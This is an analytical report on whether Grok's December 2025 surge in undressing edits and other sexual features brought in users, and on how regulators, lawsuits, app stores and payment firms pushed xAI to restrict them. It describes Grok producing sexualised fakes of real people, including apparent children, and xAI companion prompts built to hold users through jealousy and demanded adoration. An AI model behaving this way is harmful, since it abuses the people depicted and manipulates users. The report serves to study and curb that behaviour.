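# When harmful AI features bring in users, and what makes companies remove them

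## How a harmful feature can bring in users, and what can push back

Some of what people ask generative AI to produce does harm. A teenager can upload a classmate's yearbook photo and get back a fake nude. A chatbot can hold sexual conversations with a child. Companies can restrict these uses, but the same features may also bring in users and revenue, which would give companies a reason to restrict them late or not at all. Regulators, courts, app stores and card companies have each tried to give companies a reason to act sooner.

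Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*, start their history of sexual fakes in December 2017, when Reddit users made nude photos of celebrities with a face-swap model. Those early models took skill to use. By December 2025, a user of X could type a short reply under a woman's photo and have Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, post a sexualised version in the same thread. Making and spreading such an image used to take four steps: finding a tool, getting a photo, generating the fake in private and posting it somewhere else. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) point out in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* that Grok on X merged these steps into one public act.

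### Terms

Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) means nude or sexual images of a real person made or shared without their consent. It is synthetic when AI made or altered the images. News reports often call synthetic NCII "deepfake pornography", a phrase Ding and colleagues avoid because "pornography" wrongly implies consent. Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) includes AI-generated images. A nudify tool is a website, app or bot that turns a photo of a clothed person into a fake nude or sexual image. *Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem* (Gibson, Olszewski and colleagues, 2024) covers 20 paid sites, whose options ranged from undressing the person to placing them in sexual positions.

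A safeguard is anything a company builds to stop harmful output, such as refusals, filters, age checks or limits on editing photos. In *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem*, Ding and Suresh (2025) reviewed the methods that NIST, the US standards agency, lists for this purpose, including cleaning the training data, blocking certain prompts and screening finished images. Most of these methods suit large general-purpose models. A nudify tool may take only a photo and no prompt, and its operator built it to do what a safeguard would prevent. Tighter safeguards are therefore mainly an option for products that have other uses, since a nudify site can only keep running or close.

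User acquisition means gaining new users, and companies usually measure it by downloads, sign-ups or first visits. Retention is the share of users who come back after a given time, and conversion is the share who start paying. Acquisition can be high while the other two are low. For example, a scandal may lead a million curious people to download an app that nearly all of them delete within the week.

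### From feature to growth

Harmful features bring in users most visibly through novelty. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) found that activity on technical forums jumped after the press covered tools such as DeepNude, a 2019 undressing app. Even critical coverage makes people aware of a tool, and so do viral posts. *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026), from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, found that people often post nudified images publicly to humiliate the target and attract other users. When the tool replies with images in public, onlookers also see how to request one.

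A harmful feature can also bring in users by meeting demand that stricter rivals refuse. This demand can matter even when it is a small part of the market, because a permissive service may capture nearly all of it. If 2% of chatbot users want something that only one large service offers, that service can draw them from all its competitors, and they have no other large service to switch to if they tire of it.

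Sexual or provocative features may also lengthen sessions, which raises advertising income and builds habit. People who spoke to The Washington Post for *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users* said Musk championed a metric called "user active seconds" at xAI. Finally, users may pay for more output. Nudify sites sell credits, and some pay affiliates commissions of up to 50% for bringing in customers, according to an article from the computing association USENIX, so money from existing users helps recruit new ones. A paywall that looks like a restriction can also make money from a harmful feature. Fontana and colleagues cite an audit by Lefkowitz, who argued that moving Grok's image generation to a paid tier monetised the feature and left the risk in place.

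### A decision rule

A simplified rule makes the cases easier to compare. A profit-seeking company keeps a harmful feature while

added users × margin per user > the sum, over all levers, of probability × loss

A lever is an outside pressure that changes what the feature is worth to the company. Added users are the people who would leave, or would never have come, without the feature, and they are usually fewer than the people who use it. Margin is the revenue from added users minus the cost of serving them. The probability is how much keeping the feature raises the chance of a loss. The calculation excludes damages for images that already exist, since the company faces those whether or not it keeps the feature.

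Take some invented numbers. A feature adds 4 million users, each worth $3 a year, for a gain of $12 million.

| Invented threat | Chance in the year | Loss if it happens | Expected loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Government fine | 2% | $100 million | $2 million |
| Removal from app stores | 20% | $150 million | $30 million |

If the fine is the only threat, the company keeps the feature because it expects to come out $10 million ahead. Doubling the maximum fine wouldn't change that decision, since the expected loss would rise only to $4 million. At a 2% chance of a fine, a legislature would have to set the fine above $600 million to make keeping the feature unprofitable. A regulator could do the same with the original fine by raising the chance above 12%. If the app stores' threat is added to the original 2% chance of a fine, the company expects to lose $20 million by keeping the feature.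 The two threats together are enough to make keeping it unprofitable once the probability of the stores acting passes about 7%.

The speed of a penalty also matters. If a fine comes after three years, the feature has already earned $36 million, and at a 2% chance of being fined, only a fine above $1.8 billion would have outweighed that. If a store acts within a month, the feature has earned only $1 million. But if the store always warns first, the company can keep the feature until the warning comes, at little risk.

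The best-documented case of this arithmetic concerns scam advertising rather than undressing. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reproduces reporting based on internal documents that Reuters obtained from Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. In November 2024, Meta staff put revenue from the scam ads with higher legal risk at $3.5 billion every six months, and wrote that this almost certainly exceeded the cost of any settlement with regulators. Elsewhere they treated fines as certain but expected penalties of up to $1 billion, too little to outweigh the revenue. According to the November document, Meta's leaders decided to act only in response to impending regulatory action. Under a February 2025 document, the team that vetted advertisers could not take steps that would cost more than 0.15% of total revenue. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, called the documents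 a selective view, denied that the company's policy was to act only when forced to, and said the 0.15% was not a hard limit.

The rule leaves out the owner's convictions, pressure from staff and damage to the company's reputation. An owner who regards safety measures as censorship may keep a feature that loses money, and a former xAI employee described Musk that way in The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*. Staff can leave or sue. Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, alleges in a lawsuit that the company fired him for raising safety concerns, according to Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026). Damage to a company's reputation can also spread to its other businesses. Musk's rocket company SpaceX, which now sells Grok, listed the chatbot's "Spicy" and "Unhinged" modes among the risks in its share-sale filing, according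 to PC Gamer's *SpaceX has listed Grok's 'Spicy' mode as a risk*. The listing is weak evidence that the company expected harm, because US securities law pushes companies to list risks broadly.

A small operator who can reopen under a new name loses little more than a web address and some weeks of traffic when a tool is removed. ISD's *The ecosystem of nonconsensual intimate deepfake tools online* found that new versions of removed tools appeared quickly, often using the old name to attract users, and that 31 sites hosting such tools drew almost 21 million visits in May 2025. A company takes victims' losses into account only if a law, a court or a business partner makes it do so.

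### The four levers

Law means rules that a government enforces with fines, orders or prison. Much of it does not change what a company gains or loses by offering a harmful feature. Ding and colleagues read 63 US state laws on synthetic NCII and found only five that explicitly target technology companies or their products. The great majority punish the individuals who make, request or share the images. The federal Take It Down Act of 2025 requires platforms to remove reported images within 48 hours, but it does not regulate the tools that produce them.

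Liability means the damages or settlements a company pays when someone sues it. In the US, Section 230 shields online services from most liability for content others supply, so plaintiffs bring design claims, which blame the harm on how a company built its product. These cases are slow, but the sums can be large. SpaceX set aside more than $500 million for potential litigation losses. OECD's *SpaceX Faces Legal and Reputational Fallout Over Grok AI's Explicit Content* (2026), an AI-generated summary of news reports, links that reserve to Grok's sexual images.

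Apple and Google control how most people install apps, and they can remove an app without a court order. Both also take a share of what apps earn, so they too have to weigh revenue against the risks of keeping a harmful app. Legal action can prompt them to remove apps. Apple removed several nudify apps in July 2026 after legal action accusing it of tolerating them, according to *Apple is finally removing AI apps that can digitally undress anyone* (Pal, 2026). App review can also miss harmful apps. *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that researchers traced a network of over 400 apps and websites that pose as innocent tools and reveal a deepfake function after installation.

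A seller who takes card payments depends on a card network, such as Visa or Mastercard, which sets the rules, and a payment processor, which handles the payments. Either company can cut off the seller's income without proving anything in court. In 2025, 47 state attorneys general urged the big payment companies to cut off sellers of synthetic NCII and of the tools that make it. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reviews earlier research on payment and advertising restrictions and reports that they deterred sellers only to a limited extent, because sellers switched to cryptocurrency or other sources of income.

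### Adult content and abuse

Much sexual material is lawful in the US and Europe because it shows consenting adults or invented characters. Synthetic NCII is abuse because a real person did not agree to it, which is rarely clear from the picture alone. For CSAM, as Ding and Suresh note, consent is never in question, so investigators can keep databases of known illegal images and match new files against them. They can't do the same for adult images, which is one reason published figures so often count all sexual material together.

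In June 2026 the technology publication The Information reported an estimate by two former xAI employees that more than half of Grok's traffic was sexual. According to Herald Business, this covered pornographic images and videos as well as adult role-play chats, much of which may be lawful. The estimate does not show how much was abuse, and revenue figures don't either. *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps* (Sherman, 2026), a campaigner's opinion piece, puts the two companies' revenue from such apps at $3.9 billion. That figure includes Grok, which people also pay for to do ordinary work. An earlier count by the same watchdog group, the Tech Transparency Project, found $117 million in revenue for the nudify apps in both stores. Most of the gap probably comes from which apps each count includes.

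*From Underground to Mainstream Marketplaces* gives a more careful count. It examined 593 listings for AI-made sexual content on the freelance site Fiverr and found that 82.8% offered features that enable deepfakes. Even this count measures what sellers could do, not how many buyers wanted a picture of a real person. For sexual chatbots, the line between acceptable and harmful use depends on the user's age, so a usage figure means little unless we know how many users are children.

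### How much each kind of evidence can prove

Timing is the weakest kind of evidence that a harmful feature brought in users. Downloads may rise during a scandal over an undressing feature, as people debated in Grok's case, but the company may also have released a new model or bought advertising in those weeks. Timing is more useful for ruling out the feature as the cause, for instance when the growth began before the feature launched.

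Share of usage is a firmer measure, provided the reader checks what it is a share of. Fontana and colleagues sampled about 2 million public Grok conversations on X between 19 February and 27 March 2026. Grok produced an image in about 50,000 of them, and about 3% of those image conversations produced synthetic NCII, which is less than 0.1% of all the sampled conversations. Both figures leave out private use, and the sampling began weeks after X had limited Grok's image generation on the platform to paying subscribers, so the peak may well have been higher. The share also doesn't show who would have left without the feature, since some people who made these images may have joined only to do so, while others may use Grok every day for news.

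Internal documents can show what managers believed and sometimes why they acted, which outside measurements cannot. They are good evidence about a company's decisions but weaker evidence about its users. Meta staff estimated that 10.1% of the company's 2024 revenue came from scams and other prohibited ads, a figure that Meta spokesman Andy Stone later called "rough and overly-inclusive". The people who leak documents also choose which ones to pass on.

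Changes in activity after a feature or site disappears give stronger evidence of cause and effect. MrDeepfakes, a large site for synthetic NCII, closed on 5 May 2025, a week after the US House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro studied three other forums. To estimate what would have happened on each forum without these events, they built a "synthetic control", a weighted blend of the forum's other pornographic sections that had tracked the deepfake section beforehand. After the events, the deepfake section on a forum they call Website A received about 737 more posts a week than its control. A request board on the forum 4chan received about 3,300 more, but there were too few comparison boards for the test to produce a p-value below 0.1.

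Displacement, in which users or sellers move to another service after one service removes a feature, probably does not explain the whole increase. MrDeepfakes had collected about 49,000 posts in seven years, or some 130 a week, so its former users are unlikely to account for all of the increase, and demand may have been growing anyway. Website A's rise also began in March, before the vote and around a deadline under the UK's Online Safety Act. The study's design cannot separate the effect of the law from that of the closure. Evidence about removals can also show how many users a company lost, which is easy to confuse with what victims need to know, whether the total amount of abuse fell.

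Controlled tests are the strongest evidence of cause. For *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (2022), Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez Durán and colleagues recruited users of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube and hid rude or hostile posts from a randomly chosen group of them for six weeks. Among the 742 participants, those with the filter spent about 9% less time a day on Facebook and moved some of that time to sites such as Reddit, according to ProMarket's *How Toxic Content Drives User Engagement on Social Media* (2025), an account by one of the researchers. In a separate survey experiment, people who saw more toxic posts were 18% more likely to open the comments, yet some of those posts left them worse off, judging by how much payment they asked for to read more. Time spent is therefore poor evidence that people value what they see.

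The experiment tested rude text on people who already had accounts, so it is weak evidence about what attracts new users, and sexual images may work differently. Researchers could hardly give undressing tools to a random group of people. A company can, however, switch off its own feature for a random group of users and count how many stay. Records of such a test would be among the most useful documents a court could obtain.

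## Grok's undressing surge: did it bring in users?

No controlled test of Grok's image editing is public, so the available evidence on whether undressing brought people to Grok consists of counts of images and requests, outside estimates of app downloads, and the timing of both.

### How the requests spread

X users could get Grok to alter someone else's photo by tagging its account in a reply. At the end of December 2025, X also added an "edit image" option to a menu on each picture, as Digital Camera World described. Holyrood, a Scottish politics magazine, dates that feature to 29 December. The undressing requests had already begun by then. The Quint, an Indian news site, searched X and traced the first successful request of this wave to 17 December, with more from 27 December and hundreds by the 30th. On 31 December Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini, and the number of requests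 rose sharply.

Other users could see the requests people made to Grok in replies. Bouchaud (2026), in *Grok Unleashed*, a report for the research group AI Forensics, collected 50,000 posts that tagged Grok between 25 December and 1 January. Of these, 95.3% were replies, and in 97.5% of those replies the person tagging Grok had not written the original post. A woman's followers could therefore see a stranger's request and Grok's picture directly under her photo, and copy the exact wording. Many people probably did, since more than half the requests collected for the Centre for Information Resilience's *Grok'd* used similar or repeated wording. However, people asking for a bikini picture might also use similar words without copying each other.

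Most of the people in the pictures were probably not famous. Bouchaud also gathered 20,000 images Grok made for about 8,500 accounts, and an image-recognition model identified a public figure in only 6% of them.

### Counting the images

*Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), a New York Times analysis, uses image counts from Tweet Binder, a company that collects posts on X. Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's bikini picture and more than 4.4 million in the nine days from 31 December to 8 January. To estimate how many were sexual, the reporters ran two AI models on 525,000 images from the first week of January. One model identified pictures containing women, the other judged whether a picture was sexual, and the reporters checked a selection by hand. At least 41% of the images were sexualised pictures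 of women, which gives about 1.8 million when applied to the nine-day total.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit group, estimated that Grok posted about 3 million sexualised images between 29 December and 8 January. It drew a random sample of 20,000 images that Grok had posted in that period, and an AI-assisted review classed 12,995 of them, or 65%, as sexualised. CCDH then applied that share to an estimated total of 4.6 million images, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. The sample also contained 101 sexualised images that appeared to show children, which scales up to about 23,000. With so few cases, sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, not counting any mistakes about age. On 15 January, anyone could still view 29 of the 101 on X, according to Holyrood.

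CCDH's share is higher partly because it counted men and children as well as women. Its definition included sexual positions, underwear, swimwear and fluids meant to look sexual. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* notes that CCDH did not consider the prompts. This meant CCDH could not tell altered photos of strangers from pictures people had requested of themselves or of invented characters. According to Indicator, a newsletter on digital deception, by about 9 January a sizable part of the visible feed came from adult performers asking Grok to undress their own pictures for attention. The true number of abusive images on X was therefore below CCDH's 3 million, but neither analysis covered what people made privately in Grok's app or on its website.

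Another widely repeated figure comes from Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher, who counted about 6,700 sexualised images an hour over one day in early January, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026). Indicator gives 6,700 as the total for the full 24 hours. Bloomberg's version fits the other evidence much better, since the Times total works out at about 8,300 an hour. At 8,300 an hour, Grok would produce as many images in about five hours as the 43,000 videos that MrDeepfakes hosted at its peak in 2023. A bikini edit is milder than a pornographic video and far quicker to make, so the comparison is better evidence of how easy Grok was to use than of how much harm it did.

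The surge in requests was short. ISD searched X for posts asking Grok to change a woman's clothes or appearance and found more than 428,000 between November 2025 and 1 April 2026. Most were posted between the end of December and 11 January. About 33,000 were posted in February and 15,000 in March. These are counts of requests that matched a search, so they can't be used to work out how many images Grok made, but they are a fair guide to how quickly interest fell.

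A random sample that Fontana and colleagues took in February and March suggests that Grok was still complying, although ISD thought it appeared to have stopped by then. Fontana's team confirmed 1,526 conversations in which a user explicitly asked for a sexualised image of a real person and Grok supplied it. In 57 of these, the user claimed to be the person in the picture, so a few may have been consensual.

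The requests came from 839 accounts, or 4.2% of the accounts that had asked Grok for any image. Most made only one request. The 170 that made more than one produced 56% of the requests, and the nine most active produced a fifth. X had already restricted image generation through Grok's account to paying subscribers, so these users were presumably subscribers. The study has no matching sample from early January, so it can't show how far the rate had fallen. The remaining requests in March look like the habit of a small group, which matters for retention but could hardly explain millions of new users.

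### Estimates of the app's growth

*Grok Is Gaining on ChatGPT and Gemini* (Kantrowitz, 2026) reports the best-known growth figures, which come from the app-analytics firm Apptopia. Two short AIgazine articles, one on January (2026) and one on December, relay estimates from Similarweb. Social Media Today relays a Wall Street Journal report that used data from AppMagic. Appfigures' *Another Billion Dollar Month* (2026) gives a figure for iPhones only, which was high enough to put Grok among Apple's ten most downloaded apps for the first time.

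| Firm | Measure | December 2025 | January 2026 | April 2026 | Reported by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Apptopia | Downloads a day | about 500,000 (late in the month) | nearly 1 million (early in the month) | – | Kantrowitz |
| Apptopia | Share of daily US chatbot-app users | 12.0% | 15.2% | – | Kantrowitz |
| Similarweb | Downloads a month | 11 million | 16 million | – | AIgazine |
| Similarweb | Monthly app users | 47 million | 60 million | – | AIgazine |
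| AppMagic | Downloads a month | – | over 20 million | 8.3 million | Social Media Today |
| Appfigures | iPhone downloads a month | – | 7 million | – | Appfigures |

Only Apple, Google and xAI have the actual download numbers. Outside firms use their own models to estimate downloads from indirect evidence, such as store rankings and panels of phone users. Their estimates differed even before the scandal. Apptopia's late-December rate of 500,000 a day would make 15.5 million downloads in a month, while Similarweb put the whole of December at 11 million. AppMagic's January total is at least a quarter above Similarweb's. Downloads doubled by Apptopia's measure but rose by only 43% by Similarweb's, partly because Apptopia's figure is a daily peak and Similarweb's is a monthly total, which evens out spikes. Comparing each firm's figure with its own earlier one is safer than comparing figures from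 different firms.

Reuters' *Musk's AI chatbot Grok gains US market share amid sexualized images backlash* (2026) also credited Apptopia, but put Grok's market share at 17.8% in January, up from 14% in December. Reuters' shares for ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok add up to 100%, so they probably leave out every other chatbot. Fortune (2026), in an article on ChatGPT's shrinking lead, gave Apptopia's January shares as 45.3% for ChatGPT and 25.2% for Gemini. Dividing each of these and Grok's 15.2% by the sum of all three reproduces Reuters' numbers to within a tenth of a point, so both sets of figures describe the same surge.

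### What else was pushing the numbers up

Grok was growing quickly before people used it to undress strangers on this scale. Apptopia's figures show its US share rising from 1.6% in January 2025 to 12.0% that December, an average gain of a little under one point a month. It then gained 3.2 points in January 2026, the month of the scandal. Similarweb's figures show a similar pattern. App users rose from about 41 million in November to 47 million in December, and January was the fourth consecutive month of growth.

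The undressing wave can't explain growth that came before it. Other sexual features might, since Grok already offered an anime companion that would take part in sexual fantasies when prodded. Kantrowitz links such features to the finding that 82% of Grok's weekly users were male. But men also made up 77.8% of the users of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, which was not known for sexual features, so Grok's high share of men is weak evidence that sexual features drew users.

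X promoted Grok on its navigation bar and bundled access to it with paid subscriptions. Nate Elliott, an analyst at the research firm Emarketer, told Reuters that cross-promotion with X was probably the biggest reason for Grok's growth. Musk's own promotion of Grok peaked during the scandal. On 7 and 8 January, he published or reshared at least 30 posts celebrating its user numbers and features, according to a count by Indicator.

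Grok also had a free image generator, and the public replies that caused the outcry were a very small part of what people were doing with its image tools. In February an xAI executive told staff that the generator had made 6 billion images in 30 days, six times the figure Google had given for its own tool. At the height of the undressing wave, Grok's public replies on X averaged about 490,000 images a day, or a quarter of one per cent of the generator's daily average of about 200 million. The comparison is rough because the periods don't match exactly, one request can produce several pictures, and an unknown number of the private images also undressed people.

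The effect of publicity is harder to separate from that of the feature. Molla, in *Grok has been climbing Apple and Google's app store rankings*, observed the app rising in both stores as the uproar grew. In the first week of January, people who wanted to undress someone on X could use Grok's free public replies and didn't need the app. Some of those who downloaded it then must have been curious about a chatbot in the news, and others may have wanted to make such pictures in private. X later limited the replies to subscribers but left the app free, so undressing could have pushed people towards the app even as X was curbing it. Several countries blocked Grok in the same month, which would have reduced downloads.

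Record traffic on X is even weaker evidence. On 6 January Nikita Bier, X's head of product, said a four-day surge had produced the highest engagement in the company's history, and did not mention the images. US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, during those same days, and people turn to X for breaking news. Ariel (2026), in *X is Betting the Farm on Features*, attributes a later rise in downloads of the X app to the news. Downloads reached 11 million in April, long after the undressing wave had ended. Before 2026, they had last been that high in August 2024.

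The fall in Grok downloads by April could have several causes. Fewer people may have come once they could no longer undress others, as some coverage assumes, but AppMagic's two figures are three months apart and other things changed in between. According to JFeed (2026), xAI ended free access to its image generator in March and put it behind a $30 monthly subscription, and Claude and Gemini were gaining users faster by April. A download figure for February would be much more informative, because X had restricted undressing by then but the image generator was still free. A sharp fall that month would point to the restriction, and a gentle one to the later paywall.

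### Whether the newcomers stayed and paid

No published figure shows how many of January's newcomers were still using Grok in March. Similarweb's figure of 60 million monthly users doesn't measure this, because it counts a person who opened the app once the same as one who opened it every day. SpaceX later reported 117 million monthly Grok users for March, according to Social Media Today (2026). That number presumably includes people who use Grok on the web and inside X, so the two figures measure different things and don't show that Grok's users doubled.

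Few users paid for Grok directly. Fortune (2026), in an article on SpaceX's valuation, divides Grok's 1.9 million direct subscribers by its 117 million users and gets 1.6%, compared with roughly 5% for ChatGPT in 2025. This somewhat understates Grok's rate, because another 4.4 million people paid for X's premium plans, some of which include extra access to Grok. Counting all of them would raise the rate to about 5.4%, but many of them pay for X's other features and hardly use Grok, so a fair figure is somewhere in between.

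A Recon Analytics survey of 260,000 Americans found a much smaller percentage. Only 0.174% of them, or about 450 people, paid for Grok in the second quarter of 2026, according to Republic World's *Musk’s Grok Chatbot Falls Behind as ChatGPT, Claude, and Gemini Surge Ahead* (2026). The two percentages don't conflict because they measure different things, and this one is a share of everyone surveyed, including people who had never opened Grok. If it holds for all American adults, Grok has roughly half a million American subscribers, which is compatible with 1.9 million worldwide.

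App revenue rose while downloads fell. In *X's Revenue Doubled When It Split Grok Into Its Own App*, Ariel (2026) estimated the Grok app's revenue at $17 million in December, 17% more than in November, and $29 million in April. The April figure is net of Apple's and Google's fees. The December figure is probably gross, since Ariel adds it to X's revenue and compares the sum with an earlier total before fees, although the firm's general note says that its estimates are net unless stated otherwise.

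| December's $17 million is | December, net | April, net | Rise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| net | $17 million | $29 million | 71% |
| gross, with a 30% store fee | $11.9 million | $29 million | 144% |

Revenue rose strongly on either reading. The new paywall would have raised revenue from people already attached to the image tools, so an influx in January of people who wanted to undress photos is a poor explanation for the rise. But subscription revenue lags behind downloads, so some people who arrived in January may have been paying by April. The estimates do not show who paid or what they made with the tools.

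*SpaceX Listed Grok's 'Spicy' Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing* (2026), a reposted press article, reports from the company's filing that revenue from X and Grok subscriptions rose by $177 million in the first quarter of 2026, while advertising sales fell by $100 million. SpaceX blamed the fall on an overhaul of its tools for advertisers. If advertisers' unease over the scandal caused even part of the fall, the scandal reduced advertising revenue in the same months that it may have brought in users.

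### Sexual use and abusive use

The strongest claim that sexual content accounted for much of Grok's use comes from two former xAI employees, who estimated that it made up "well over half" of traffic. Grace Kay and Theo Wayt reported the estimate in The Information and attributed much of the consumer demand to Grok's looser content rules (quoted in Gruber, 2026). Herald Business reports that even xAI's coding model received many requests for pornography, apparently because it cost less to use.

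This comes from two people with inside knowledge, but it is an estimate, and the published passage does not define traffic. If traffic means messages, someone who spends an evening in a role-play chat counts for far more than someone who asks one question, so a minority of users could produce a majority of the traffic.

The figure also doesn't measure abuse, because it counts fakes of real people together with invented characters, consenting adults and erotic conversation. It therefore doesn't contradict the 3% that Fontana and colleagues found for fakes of real people in public image conversations. Neither figure gives the share of private images that undress a real person, which would be more useful.

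If users came for sexual content in general, xAI could have refused to undress real people and still kept most of those who wanted pornography and role-play. It would then have lost far less than "well over half" of its traffic by ending the abuse.

### How much undressing added

According to Similarweb, Grok's downloads rose by 11.7% in December and its monthly users by 13.8%. At the same growth rates, it would have had about 12.3 million downloads and 53.5 million app users in January. Similarweb's estimates for January were 16 million and 60 million, which is about 3.7 million more downloads and 6.5 million more users. By this rough estimate, close to half of January's growth in users was above the existing trend. There were more extra users than extra downloads, which suggests that some of these users already had the app and opened it again. Apptopia's data are consistent with the extra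 downloads, since one week at double the usual rate would add 3.5 million.

That excess includes the effects of everything unusual about January: the undressing itself, curiosity about the scandal, Musk's promotion and the usual boost from new phones at Christmas. Undressing probably accounts for part of it and could account for most, particularly if one counts people drawn by the publicity. The scandal could also have added more users than the excess suggests, because Grok's growth might otherwise have slowed in January and because app data miss anyone who started using Grok inside X. But undressing does not explain Grok's rise from 1.6% to 12.0% of the US market, and nobody has shown that the people it attracted stayed.

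The extra users were probably worth little to xAI as customers. If the undressing feature brought in all 3.7 million extra downloads, and those people subscribed at Grok's overall rate of 1.6%, there would be about 59,000 new subscribers. At the $10 to $30 a month cited in press reports, they would bring in $0.6 million to $1.8 million a month, compared with app revenue of $29 million in April. People who come for sexual images may be more willing to pay than average, so the true amount could be several times higher and still be a minor part of the business.

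However, user growth may have mattered more to xAI that winter than subscription income, because rising user numbers can support a high valuation even if the users never pay. SpaceX bought the company in February in a deal that valued xAI at $250 billion, and SpaceX was preparing to sell its own shares to the public.

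## How xAI set Grok's safeguards, and what made it tighten them

### The choices of 2025

xAI loosened its rules on sexual material during the months when Musk was pressing for more users. The Washington Post described the change in February 2026, after interviewing more than half a dozen former employees of X and xAI, along with people familiar with Musk's thinking. After leaving his government role in May 2025, Musk was constantly at xAI's offices. In meeting after meeting he promoted "user active seconds", which measures how long people spend talking to the chatbot.

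Some of the newspaper's claims rest on documents, but most rest on people it did not name.

| Claim | Basis |
| --- | --- |
| xAI asked staff to accept work with sexual and disturbing material | A copy of the waiver, confirmed by two former employees |
| xAI told its chatbot companions to use sex and emotion to hold users | Source code that the reporters obtained and verified |
| Musk promoted "user active seconds" | Two people |
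| xAI once told staff to skip sexual material, then changed the rule | Three people on the old rule, two on the change |
| X's safety teams repeatedly warned managers about sexual images of children and celebrities | Two people |
| The AI safety team had two or three members for most of 2025 | Two people |
| Grok complied with about 90% of undressing requests | One person's estimate |

The documents are the strongest evidence, but they mainly concern fictional characters. xAI instructed Ani, its anime companion, to expect the user's "UNDIVIDED ADORATION" and to be extremely jealous. It told another companion to ask a fun question whenever the conversation stalled. This is good evidence that xAI used sexual and emotional content to keep people chatting. None of the documents the reporters describe shows a manager approving the undressing of real people to gain users.

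The change to the reviewing rule affected Grok itself, because the model learns from outputs labeled by the hundreds of "AI tutors" xAI employs. xAI had told people on several teams to skip sexual material so that Grok would not learn to produce it. By summer 2025, staff could label AI-made nudes, according to one person who worked on the image generator. Training on such labels makes a model better at producing the sexual images that a filter must later catch.

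That person also said that requests to undress someone had been common since the spring. The 90% figure is one worker's impression, and nobody has published the logs that could confirm it. Other evidence also shows the problem was visible long before December. In June 2025 a post on X about such requests drew more than 27 million views. In August a coalition of consumer groups asked for an investigation of Grok's new "spicy" mode, citing federal and state consumer law, in the Consumer Federation of America's *Spicy Grok Request for Investigation Consumer Coalition* (2025). Managers therefore had several months' notice. The public evidence that they knew about the problem and left it alone is much stronger than the evidence that they kept it for the sake of growth.

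Poor organisation may explain part of the delay. X and xAI had merged in March 2025, but two people said that X's safety staff struggled to work out which xAI team to contact. The tiny AI safety team mainly handled dangers such as cyberweapons. Other safety work depended on a few senior leaders, three of whom announced in early December that they were leaving, just before X gave everyone the image editor.

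Musk, xAI and X did not answer the newspaper's detailed questions. In January Musk had said that he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok", that Grok refused illegal requests, and that xAI immediately fixed any failure caused by "adversarial hacking" of prompts. The first statement could be true and still not address most of the complaint, since many of the images showed people in bikinis or underwear. Hacking poorly explains the December wave, because people were publicly tagging Grok with plain, repetitive requests.

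Devin Kim, an engineer, is suing xAI over his dismissal. *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight, 2026) alleges that Jimmy Ba, an xAI co-founder and Kim's supervisor, called AI safety "useless" and rejected Kim's proposals, while Musk expected the company to obey the law and test its models. Kim had complained about thin safety resources in December 2024, after xAI released an image generator, but most of his warnings concerned weapons and bias, and xAI dismissed him three months before the undressing wave. His account is therefore better evidence of how one senior manager treated safety than of why Grok generated undressed images of people.

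Ashley St. Clair, a writer whom Grok users targeted, told The Washington Post that Musk was "intimately involved" with Grok's outputs and had often shown her messages in which he asked engineers to make it more "based". She was in a custody dispute with Musk, and Kim wants damages from the company, so both have a stake in how people see Musk. The two accounts are compatible, since an owner can want both legally required tests and a more provocative chatbot.

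### The pressure in January 2026

X and xAI made their main changes within a month, while several governments, US senators and Apple were pressing them. Ofcom (2026), the UK's communications regulator, gives the dates of its own steps and of the European Commission's case. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Faces California AG Probe Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026) reported that California had opened an investigation, and the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (2026) covers the demand that followed.

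| January 2026 | Pressure | Response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | Ofcom asks X to explain the images | – |
| 8–9 | – | X limits image requests to Grok's account to paying subscribers |
| 9 | Three US senators ask Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their stores | – |
| 10–11 | Indonesia and then Malaysia temporarily block Grok | – |
| 12 | Ofcom opens a formal investigation of X | – |
| 14 | California opens an investigation of xAI | X announces limits on editing pictures of real people |
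| 16 | California orders xAI to stop | – |
| 26 | The European Commission opens a case against X | – |
| By 30 | Apple rejects Grok updates and threatens to remove the app | xAI submits a version that Apple accepts |

KQED's *Elon Musk's AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* dates the paywall to 8 January, while other accounts date it to the 9th, probably because the change came late in the evening, California time.

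### What each restriction left open

The paywall came after a week of bad press and three or four days after Ofcom's first contact. It stopped free users from tagging Grok's account on X to make or alter a picture, but the separate Grok app and website stayed open to everyone. In a complaint quoted in AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026), Virginia's lawyers argue that the paywall did not stop the abuse and "simply made that generation profitable". That slightly overstates the case, because a paywall reduces the number of people who can make a request, and payment details make the remaining users easier to trace. But subscribers could still do everything that free users had been able to do the day before.

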